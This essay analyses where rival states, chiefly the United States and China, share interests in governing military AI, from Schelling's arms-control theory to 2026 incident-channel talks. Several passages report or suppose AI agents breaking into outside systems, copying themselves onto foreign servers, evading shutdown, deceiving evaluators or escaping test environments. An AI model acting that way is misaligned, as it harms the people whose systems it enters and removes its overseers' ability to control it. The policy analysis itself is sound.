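The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave the classic account of such overlaps in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They held that relations between military rivals are never pure conflict, as Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) recounts. Enemies can share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, limiting its violence if it happens, and lowering the costs and risks of preparing for it.

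In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that Washington and Moscow both had reason to prevent false alarms, panic and loss of control, and to avoid being dragged into war by a third party. He argued that they also shared an interest in making surprise attack less rewarding for both of them, unless one had already decided to attack. If striking first brings a large advantage, even a peaceful state may strike because it fears that its rival is about to.

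Rival states can have interests in common without trusting each other. Schelling thought that two governments might find it harder to recognise their common interest if they had to pretend to trust each other. Ancient rulers who hated each other exchanged hostages for reassurance, and drank wine from the same glass so that neither could poison the other without poisoning himself.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis writes that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy, the area where most people would expect the most conflict. The idea was hard to accept in the late 1950s, when an American who spoke of common interests with Moscow could look soft on communism. In a preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalls that it surprised a former British defence minister, who knew that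 enemies could have some interests in common but had assumed that these were separate from the conflict. A single measure often involves both common and conflicting interests. For example, a rule on where uncrewed ships may sail in a strait prevents collisions, which both states want, but it also affects who controls the strait, which they dispute.

Saving money is the least secure of the three shared interests. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that arm partly because stronger forces get them better terms in disputes. They can limit this competition, but only up to a point. Arms bought for deterrence make peace more expensive and therefore less attractive compared with war, so the rival feels less safe and arms too. Doubts about the other side's motives do not cause this wasteful spending in the model, so better information about motives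 would not end it.

### Wanting the same outcome and fearing the same one

In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), the American political scientist Arthur Stein described two situations in which selfish states do better by deciding jointly. He reprinted the article in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

In a dilemma of common interests, both states prefer a particular outcome to the one they will reach if each decides alone, but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose two states, A and B, are deciding how thoroughly to test their military AI. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's ranking is listed first.

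| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts testing** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by cutting its testing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore cut and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Stein argues that states need an agreement that defines cheating and lets each side spot it quickly to escape this dilemma. His example is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons.

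In a dilemma of common aversions, two states prefer different outcomes but want to avoid the same one. Suppose two uncrewed ships approach a narrow channel from opposite ends.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| **A goes** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |

When ships from two rival states are on course to collide, both states most want to avoid the collision, but each would like its own ship to go first. If both ships wait out of caution, each state is worse off than if it had let the other through. A simple convention about who goes first solves the problem, and it needs no inspectors because a ship that ignores it immediately puts itself in danger. Stein's real-world example is air traffic control, where international rules require enough English-speaking controllers to talk to any foreign pilot who does not know the local language. A state that breaks such a convention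 usually does so openly, to force the others to accept a different one.

Conventions can still be unfair. Stein writes that a rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens at a road junction would prevent crashes just as well as one that the car on the right goes first, but the Cadillac driver would never have to wait. Similarly, a large navy might propose that smaller vessels always give way.

The earlier example of two states deciding whether to race with military AI fits neither table. There, each state did best when both held back, and it raced only because it doubted its rival. Stein calls this an assurance game and thinks states can solve it once they know each other's preferences. The distinction matters when choosing a measure, because talks and exchanges of information may be enough in an assurance game but do not remove the temptation to cheat in a prisoner's dilemma.

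### What if a state cares about who gains more?

Stein assumes that each state looks only at its own results. Joseph Grieco challenged this assumption in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that because no world government protects states from each other, a state has to worry that its partner will use today's gains against it later. It may therefore reject an agreement that would benefit both if its partner would gain more.

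*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) discusses the formula Grieco used for this. A measure's value to a state is the state's own gain minus *k* times its partner's lead, where *k* is how much that lead worries the state. If a measure gains state A 3 and state B 1, A leads by 2, and the measure is worth 1 − 2*k* to B. B will refuse it if *k* is greater than 0.5. At *k* = 0.8, for example, the measure is worth −0.6 to B.

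A can make the agreement acceptable to B by giving B some of A's gain. If A transfers an amount *t*, B gains 1 + *t* and A's lead shrinks to 2 − 2*t*. The measure is now worth 1 + *t* − 0.8(2 − 2*t*) to B, or 2.6*t* − 0.6, so B breaks even when *t* is about 0.23. A small transfer is enough because it both raises B's gain and narrows A's lead. At that point, A keeps about 2.77 and B has about 1.23, so A still gains more than twice as much. In practice, the transfer might be training for B's engineers or access to A's safety research, though A would have to make sure these did not also improve B's weapons.

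If both states cared only about their lead over each other, no transfer could help, because every gain for one would be an equal loss for the other. Stein accepts that such states would have no common interests, but he points out that this cannot be true of every pair in a world with more than two states. If A and B both lose ground to C, they have a common interest against C.

Lieshout objects that Grieco neglects what happens if the states do not agree. Suppose that without the measure both would lose 1, perhaps because their drones keep colliding. B then accepts even without a transfer, because −0.6 is better than −1. The worse the shared danger, the more inequality a state will tolerate. For example, it will join an alliance that mostly benefits its ally if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy.

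In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal found that concern about relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less so among several. To extend the example, suppose B has four partners, of which A gains 3 and the others gain 1 each, and B worries about their average lead. That lead is only 0.5, so at *k* = 0.8 the measure is worth 0.6 to B, and B accepts. This argument applies better to a United Nations agreement than to one between the United States and China, which probably each worry about the other far more than about anyone else. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states were not already in a prisoner's dilemma. A rule about which ship goes first should therefore survive rivalry better than a promise to test thoroughly.

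Robert Powell argued that states care about a rival's lead because the rival might turn its gains into military force. The lead therefore matters when force is a realistic option and matters little when a state would lose more from war than it could gain. The three scholars debated these points in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to care about relative gains, and he complained that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on those assumptions.

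If Powell is right, *k* depends on the measure as well as on the two states. A government has little reason to mind if its rival benefits slightly more from a hotline, because the rival cannot use it to attack. It has much more reason to mind a limit on AI chips that leaves its rival ahead.

### Agreeing to cooperate and fighting over the terms

States that agree to cooperate may still disagree about how to do it, as Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 study of international communications. Several possible agreements may each leave everyone better off than no agreement, but they divide the benefits differently, and the more powerful states can often decide which one is adopted.

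Stein gives radio frequencies as an example. Countries could claim free frequencies by using and registering them, which kept interference low. As the number of countries grew and the airwaves filled up, developing countries demanded a planned allocation that would give them more of the spectrum. Everyone disliked interference, but for a country with no frequency, being unable to broadcast was worse, so some preferred to jam an occupied frequency in the hope that the other broadcaster would give up.

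Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that in most attempts at cooperation, states must first bargain over terms and then enforce them. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have more reason to keep an agreement, but also more reason to hold out for a better one. Governments that expect early rules on military AI to last for decades may therefore argue over definitions for years, even if all of them want rules.

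Schelling suggested combining measures because a single measure often favours one side, while the biases in a package tend to cancel out. For example, a rule keeping surveillance drones away from coasts would favour the coastal state, and a rule against using coastal radar to jam passing drones would favour the state that sends them. Rivals might accept both rules together even if they had rejected each one alone.

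They can also avoid the argument by writing nothing down. When Schelling wrote in 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons without a formal agreement or any right to inspect each other. Each held off because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. The arrangement was quick to make and easy to leave, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

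### Avoiding accidental war

Proposals for AI usually name five common interests, and governments have endorsed some of them. The most familiar is avoiding accidental war. But a state that fears war may still gain from the risk of it. Jervis explains that even a limited move in a crisis puts pressure on the other side, because nobody can be sure where the violence will end. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

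Suppose a state values ending a rival's patrols at 10 and avoiding a war at 1,000. If dangerous manoeuvres would end the patrols, the state gains from them as long as they raise the chance of war by less than 1 percentage point. This may be why, as Redden and Saunders argue, China sometimes broke collision rules on purpose near American surveillance craft. The United States has also found risk useful. Jervis quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that Washington could not accept a level of stability that ruled out using nuclear weapons first, because it relied on that threat to protect its allies.

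Autonomous weapons make this kind of pressure easier to apply, because a government can send a drone across a border and blame the software if the rival reacts badly.

A hotline is still in both sides' interest, since even a state that exploits the risk of war wants to be able to stop in time. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and according to Jervis this convinced Kennedy that the crisis had become too dangerous to continue. A minimum distance between drones is harder to agree on because, while it would prevent collisions, it would also remove the pressure one side was using to push the other back.

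### Human authority over nuclear weapons

No government wants a software error to start a nuclear war. If each state would keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons whatever its rival did, the states are in what Stein calls a no-conflict situation, where each gets the outcome it prefers without any agreement. A joint pledge would then be easy to sign but would change little.

A state tempted to automate retaliation could get some of the benefit without building such a system. It could keep humans in control and still deter a first strike by leaving its rival unsure whether retaliation is automatic.

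The shared fear is a much better basis for a general pledge than for inspections. An inspector who could confirm that a person must approve every launch would also learn how the order travels from that person to the missiles, and therefore where to cut the connection. Each side would probably prefer to install its own safeguards and explain the general method to the other, as the United States did with permissive action links.

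### Keeping dangerous capabilities from non-state groups

Schelling's concern about third parties applies to AI. A terrorist group could use an AI agent to shut down one country's power grid and make the attack look like the work of a rival state. The two governments might be at war before anyone found the culprit.

Some governments, though, support armed groups abroad or tolerate criminal hackers who attack only foreigners. These governments gain when the groups become more capable, and they can hide their own operations among those of the criminals. Rival states have a stronger common interest in keeping such groups from getting weapons that would threaten everyone. A government may hope to control where hackers strike, but it can't count on keeping an engineered virus from infecting its own population.

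Even when states share a fear, the measures that address it affect them unequally. Suppose governments considered banning the release of powerful AI models that anyone can download and modify. A country whose companies sell access to closed models would lose little and might gain customers, while a country whose companies attract users by giving models away would lose one of its main ways to compete. The second country is in B's position in the worked example, and it might refuse unless it received something in return.

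Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would be easier to agree on, because they would make biological weapons harder to build and would not change which country leads in AI. Warnings about specific plots would also give neither side much advantage, although a government might withhold a warning to protect its source.

### Not losing control of AI systems

Rival governments can have a common aversion to losing control of a powerful AI system and still disagree about whether to slow down. No government wants a system that ignores its orders, but a state may gain from running the risk. Suppose a lead in AI is worth 20 to a state, and a loss of control would take 100 from every state. A state expects to gain from racing if it thinks that racing adds less than a 20 per cent chance of disaster. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, it expects to gain 10. A rival that fears disaster just as much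 but puts the chance at 30 per cent expects to lose 10.

The state that races also endangers others. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent, its rival has an expected loss of 10, even though it had no say in the decision.

Stein analyses a similar mistake about overgrazing, which is to think that herders who share a pasture have a common aversion because they all dislike seeing it ruined. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each herder's worst outcome is to hold back while the others do not. A convention will therefore not save the pasture unless someone watches the herds. States that think they could win the AI race safely are in the same position, and a joint statement about keeping control would not stop them from racing.

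Research into the likelihood of losing control of AI could change this. If both governments came to believe that their own racing added a 30 per cent chance of disaster, each would have reason to hold back, regardless of what the other did. But the research could also find that the danger is small, which would make racing more attractive.

Rivals have a stronger common interest in containing a system that has already escaped, because it may spread to any country. They could exchange methods for detecting and shutting down such systems. But a government might hesitate to share them, because a rival that knew the methods could build agents that avoid being shut down.

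### Reliable testing

A government is safer if its neighbour's drones never attack by mistake, but in a war it would want them to miss. It therefore has an interest in its neighbour testing the drones' safeguards, but not their accuracy.

A state may also benefit from testing its own weapons poorly, because it can field them sooner while its neighbours bear some of the danger from a malfunction. Keeping test results secret can help it deter attack. Common testing standards would also raise the relative-gains problem, because the country with less experience would learn more from them.

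Better testing can make both sides less safe. Schelling asked whether the United States and the Soviet Union might each be better off if neither could predict how well its missiles would destroy the other's in a surprise attack. A general who doubts that a first strike will work is less likely to recommend one. Schelling suggested that the two countries could preserve this doubt by banning the large weapons tests that would remove it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI system for finding submarines that carry nuclear missiles. If thorough tests convinced one side that it could find all of the other's submarines at once, it might be tempted to strike first. The other side, knowing this, might attack before that could happen.

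## How can common interests be identified in practice?

Theory can suggest where the interests of rival states might overlap, but it cannot establish whether two particular governments both want a particular agreement. Researchers have tried four ways of finding out: listing the risks that both states face, comparing what officials and companies on each side have written, screening topics for the harm that cooperation could do, and bringing experts together to propose measures.

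### Starting from a list of risks

UNIDIR began its project on confidence-building measures with a list of risks, because governments need a shared vocabulary before they can discuss a risk together. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) sorts the risks into two clusters, drawing partly on interviews with seven experts.

| Cluster | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of the technology | Safety | A system fails when conditions differ from those in its training |
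| | Cybersecurity | An attacker copies a model by recording how it responds to many inputs |
| | Human–machine interaction | An operator trusts a system too much to notice its mistakes |
| Risks to global security | Miscalculation | A faulty forecasting tool misleads a government about an enemy |
| | Escalation | Software that advises commanders prompts one of them to escalate |
| | Proliferation | Someone adapts widely available software to help make weapons |

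The next step is to trace how a technical fault could lead to conflict. In one of Puscas's scenarios, a surveillance drone strays across a contested border because its vision software fails over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, and the neighbouring state may mistake this for an attack. Negotiators could ask what the two governments might do at each stage, such as testing the software over similar terrain or phoning each other after the drone crosses the border.

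To identify common interests, negotiators need to ask of each risk on their list whether one state would benefit if it happened to the other. Both governments may fear that someone will copy their AI models, for example, yet each might be glad to copy the other's. Neither government gains when a drone strays by accident, so preventing that is more likely to be a common interest.

Puscas does not prioritize the risks in the taxonomy or propose measures, and leaves that work to states. Other lists divide the subject differently, and some are written from one country's perspective. Puscas notes that a 2020 RAND taxonomy, for example, assesses the risks of military AI from that of the United States.

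### Comparing what each side has written

A government's domestic documents give some idea of what worries it when it is not negotiating. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells audiences at home.

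The researchers read each document line by line and marked every passage about a risk or a way of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University database. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two of the researchers then judged separately how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

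They found strong overlap on only four subjects. Documents from both countries favoured telling users about the AI systems they deal with, making those systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting companies, academics and others. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, watermarks and model testing, and weak on privacy, legal liability and what developers should disclose.

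The details are often more useful than the ratings. American and Chinese documents both mention the danger that AI could help someone make chemical weapons. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed how much a model helps beyond what people can already find on the internet. A think tank linked to the Chinese government instead treated hazardous chemicals as a type of illegal content in its tests of models, in the same category as gambling and pornography. A model could pass such a test by refusing to discuss banned substances and still help a chemist solve a production problem if the chemist didn't name them.

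The Chinese and American quotations in the sample come from different mixes of sources. Companies supplied 48 per cent of the Chinese quotations but only 12 per cent of the American ones, while the US federal executive supplied 85 per cent of the American ones. Some apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between companies and governments. Some of the agreement is also weak, because much of the Chinese support for consulting outsiders comes from scholars' draft laws, which have no legal force.

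Documents go out of date quickly too. The analysis relies heavily on Biden's order, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. Chinese concerns have also changed. In 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in China about models that copy themselves or evade human control, but much less than in the United States. By September 2026, guidance from a Chinese standards committee mentioned models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

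The main weakness of this method is that states can hold similar views without having common interests. Two governments may both write that missiles must be reliable without either wanting the other to have reliable missiles. The method can also miss interests that nobody writes down. Both states might like to discuss faults in their systems for warning of nuclear attack, but neither is likely to publish a white paper about its own faults. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that common ground does not necessarily show where talks would be most valuable.

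### Screening topics for the harm they could do

Even if two states want to work on the same problem, one may learn something dangerous from the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) looks for topics where this is unlikely. It considers whether cooperation could make AI more capable everywhere, give the rival an advantage, expose secrets, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

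They apply these criteria to protocols, verification, evaluations and infrastructure. Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
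| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and research on verification may be good areas for rivals to cooperate on. They consider cooperation on evaluations and infrastructure harder, but they don't advise states to avoid it.

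Protocols are the least risky area for rival states to cooperate on because they mostly contain what everyone already knows, although states have sometimes used international standards to favour their own companies. Verification systems, like AI chips, could contain hidden back doors, but their designers could reduce this risk by publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. Shared computers are riskier because a state could use them to build something harmful.

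Evaluations are a difficult case because testers want to see the most a model can do, and the techniques that reveal this can also improve the model. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on many tasks. Developers have since built that instruction into some of their models.

A government needs to know the benefits of cooperation as well as the harms, but this kind of screening covers only the harms. Bucknall and colleagues deliberately leave aside the specific benefits in each area. Suppose one exchange would bring each state a benefit of 2 and a harm of 1, while another would bring a benefit of 10 and a harm of 4. Screening for harm favours the first, although the second leaves each state better off by 6 instead of 1. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements. All 22 researchers list institutions in Europe or North America,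 and Chinese officials might disagree with them about what is secret.

An area can contain topics that are safer than its overall rating suggests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) builds on this work but includes some risk evaluations among its "areas of mutual interest", alongside some verification methods and standards for managing risk. It compares these areas to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing to sell aircraft.

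### Bringing experts together

Experts can suggest measures that no document contains and can immediately object to each other's ideas. At the 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then split into groups to design measures. They proposed hotlines, incident sharing, watermarks, joint red teaming, shared datasets and evaluations, published reports on what a model can do and where it fails, and table-top exercises in which participants act out a crisis.

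The proceedings name 23 authors from ten institutions, including Anthropic, Microsoft and the Center for a New American Security. None of the ten is Chinese or Russian. Some participants chose to remain anonymous, so the list may be incomplete, but the workshop seems to have designed measures for rival states without Chinese or Russian participants.

In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues report several explanations from researchers. Some thought the Chinese military saw measures like the hotline as a disadvantage that made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another thought Chinese officials feared blame for passing on bad news. These explanations call for different remedies. If officials fear blame, clear orders to answer might help, but such orders are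 unlikely if the leadership objects to the hotline itself. Chinese participants, who were absent from the workshop, might have helped it choose between the explanations.

The participants were also unsure what would persuade states to join. One suggestion was to share data with states that accepted monitoring, but the United States and China already have plenty.

Track II dialogues include people from both sides. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, scientists from China and Western countries have agreed on quite specific proposals. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), they called in 2023 for leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. At a later meeting in Beijing, they set "red lines" that included AI systems copying themselves or deceiving regulators. But scientists who attend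 such meetings probably worry about these dangers more than their governments do.

Exercises can test what people would do as well as what they recommend. If Chinese and American teams acted out the drone's border crossing and each waited for the other to call first, they would find a gap in the hotline agreement that they might have missed in discussion. However, players may hide their real plans from a rival, and Shoker and colleagues warn that even simulations are hard to organise when trust is low.

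### When stated interests mislead

All four methods depend on what people say they want, and a government may claim to share an interest to be polite. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the United States and China both said they wanted to work with other countries on governing AI, but so broadly that it was unclear whether they agreed on anything.

A state's public statements can also be part of its competition with a rival. In May 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he did not think the United States and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* quotes him as saying the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who read this might conclude that an American offer to share best practices was meant to spread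 American rules. The offer could still be in China's interest, but Beijing would have reason to argue about whose practices the two sides adopted.

Other statements are sincere but too general to act on. After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They could easily agree that warnings are a good idea but disagree about whether any particular incident calls for one.

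Rival states can also use the same words for different aims. At the time of the May talks, Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested that the two sides could share best practices on AI's social effects, such as its impact on youth employment. Translation adds to the difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so one side may read an agreement on "AI safety" as being about preventing accidents while the other reads it as being about protecting the state.

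Negotiators can reduce these problems by turning each stated interest into a specific action. For example, they could ask whether a rival would tell them within a day if one of its AI agents broke into a hospital's network, rather than whether it supports safe AI. They should also ask what the rival would want in return and which incidents it would refuse to report. As with easy measures, negotiators may learn more from a refusal than from general agreement.

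### A worked case: exchanging methods for testing AI models

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States expected to exchange with China "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, which makes the exchange easier for both sides to accept.

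"Best practices" could mean several things, from a form for reporting results to joint tests of rival states' models. The four methods lead to different conclusions about each.

| What the states would exchange | List of risks | Documents | Screening for harm | 2023 workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for describing and reporting tests | Useful for any risk that tests can measure | Both want standard tests | Minimal risk, as a protocol | Suggested sharing test procedures |
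| Reliability tests for civilian products | Safety | Strong overlap on reliability | Low risk if the skills tested are not sensitive | Suggested sharing basic tests |
| Tests for false or biased content | Escalation, through disinformation | Agreement in general, with different ideas of harmful content | Few secrets involved | Suggested sharing requests that models should refuse |
| Tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Proliferation | Moderate overlap, probably growing | Could expose secrets | Suggested using public information |
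| Joint tests of each other's models | Depends on the test | Different views of outside testers | More chances to do damage | Suggested joint red teaming |

The list of risks is a poor guide to where to start. It supports every row, since testing can address something in almost every category.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared Chinese and American documents and found that both countries want developers to test models before and after release, and want standard ways of doing so. But Chinese tests paid more attention to politically sensitive content, and American ones to capabilities that threaten national security. This gap may be closing, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments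 discuss tests for national-security capabilities, and that separate technical talks cover the reliability and robustness of commercial products.

Screening for harm casts doubt on the first of those recommendations, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain expert knowledge of how to make one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid revealing secrets by working on tests for false or biased content instead, but the two governments' values differ most on these tests. The China specialist Matt Sheehan said in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), "We are not going to help Beijing red-team their censorship systems."

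The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which tests to share. The states have the strongest common interest in tests for dangerous capabilities, because neither wants terrorists to have biological weapons, but sharing these tests is also the most dangerous. Sharing tests for biased content would be less dangerous, but the states disagree about what counts as a good result.

In their workshop paper, Shoker and colleagues suggest that AI companies share only datasets that contain public, if sometimes hard to find, information about dangerous materials. They add that this is less risky now than it may be later, if models start to discover new compounds. Lawyers would still have to check each dataset, because American export rules restrict what companies can tell foreigners about some technologies with military uses.

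Joint tests are the hardest to arrange, because they would give a rival access to the model. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models to train their own, a practice called distillation. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that China called the accusation "groundless". Whether or not the accusation is true, American companies are unlikely to want Chinese testers to put thousands of questions to an unreleased model.

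All four methods support an exchange of rules for describing and reporting tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes common protocols for classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results. Differences in these details can greatly change a result. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2 per cent of attempts. One laboratory asks once and reports a 2 per cent chance of success. Another asks 100 times and reports the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, if the attempts are independent. A government that compared the two figures without knowing the test conditions would badly misjudge which country's model was safer.

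Without verification, a report that followed agreed rules could still be false or incomplete. But the rules would make honest results easier to understand, at little risk to either side.

The two governments would also need people to carry out the exchange. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US federal body for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no specialised central body, and at least four ministries and agencies share the work. In 2024 Sheehan thought it likely that neither country fundamentally understood the testing systems the other was developing. An easy first exchange might therefore be for each government to explain who tests AI models in its country, what they test for, and whether they can stop a release.

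## What have the United States and China said they share?

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans said that the two sides had compared approaches to AI safety, and that the American delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese also acknowledged risks, but they protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to lead in governing AI. Both sides said they had an interest in managing risks, but neither said which ones. Talks this general can make a government surer of little except what worries its rival. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

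In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a much more definite agreement that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. The agreement concerned confidence in human control over a single decision, but neither government explained how the other could check it.

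### From Beijing to Washington

AI came up again in May 2026, when President Trump visited Xi in Beijing. The Straits Times reports that the two sides discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. The American side said the two countries shared an interest in keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, which was the purpose of the protocol that Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted. To rely on such a protocol, each government would need to be confident that the other controlled its own companies, since American precautions achieve little if a terrorist can get a similar model from China.

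Both governments also claimed stability in their wider relationship, but Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts of the summit and finds that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasized a set of deals, and Beijing a doctrine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the American wording was "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", the same three words that Chinese state media use. Chinese officials often take respect to include respect for their position on Taiwan, so the two governments may still disagree about what respect requires.

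Chinese scholars were fairly hopeful about what the summit meant for AI. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argued that it had helped move AI talks into a more pragmatic framework. The specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, were less certain what the new consultation channels would achieve.

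In 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, including an Australian government health portal, according to VOA. The break-ins made the danger of a crisis that no government had ordered much more concrete.

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" and as part of consultations on economics and trade. The officials who negotiate tariffs were also discussing AI. They meet often, which helps, but neither man runs the armed forces or intelligence agencies that would have to act on a warning.

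Xi came to Washington a few days later. According to the White House's fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits but had only "agreed to establish" a communication channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on the channel the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

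Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the wording the American side has adopted, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The name matters little, but one government could in the same way announce a shared commitment about weapons when the other has only declined to object.

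The incident channel serves the clearest common interest in these announcements, which is that neither country wants to mistake the other's accident for an attack. A warning could make the receiving government surer of its rival's intentions in that one case. Regular use would also show how well the rival monitors its AI systems.

The presidents agreed on much less beyond that. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Trump was willing to warn China about accidents, but not to slow down or share technology. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he was not looking to "open it up".

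### What the incident channel lacked

The morning after the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

The choice of trigger matters because the candidates cover different events. Bessent's proposal in New York concerned threats to national security. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent copied itself onto a server at a Chinese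 university and did no damage, Triolo's trigger would require a warning but Chan's would not. Under Bessent's, the two governments could argue for days about whether the incident threatened national security.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report an accident if its rival might otherwise suspect an attack. It will not report an attack it ordered, though it might pass on what it knows about an attack by criminals. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would therefore need a way to reach the leaders, as well as technical staff who can explain what an agent is doing.

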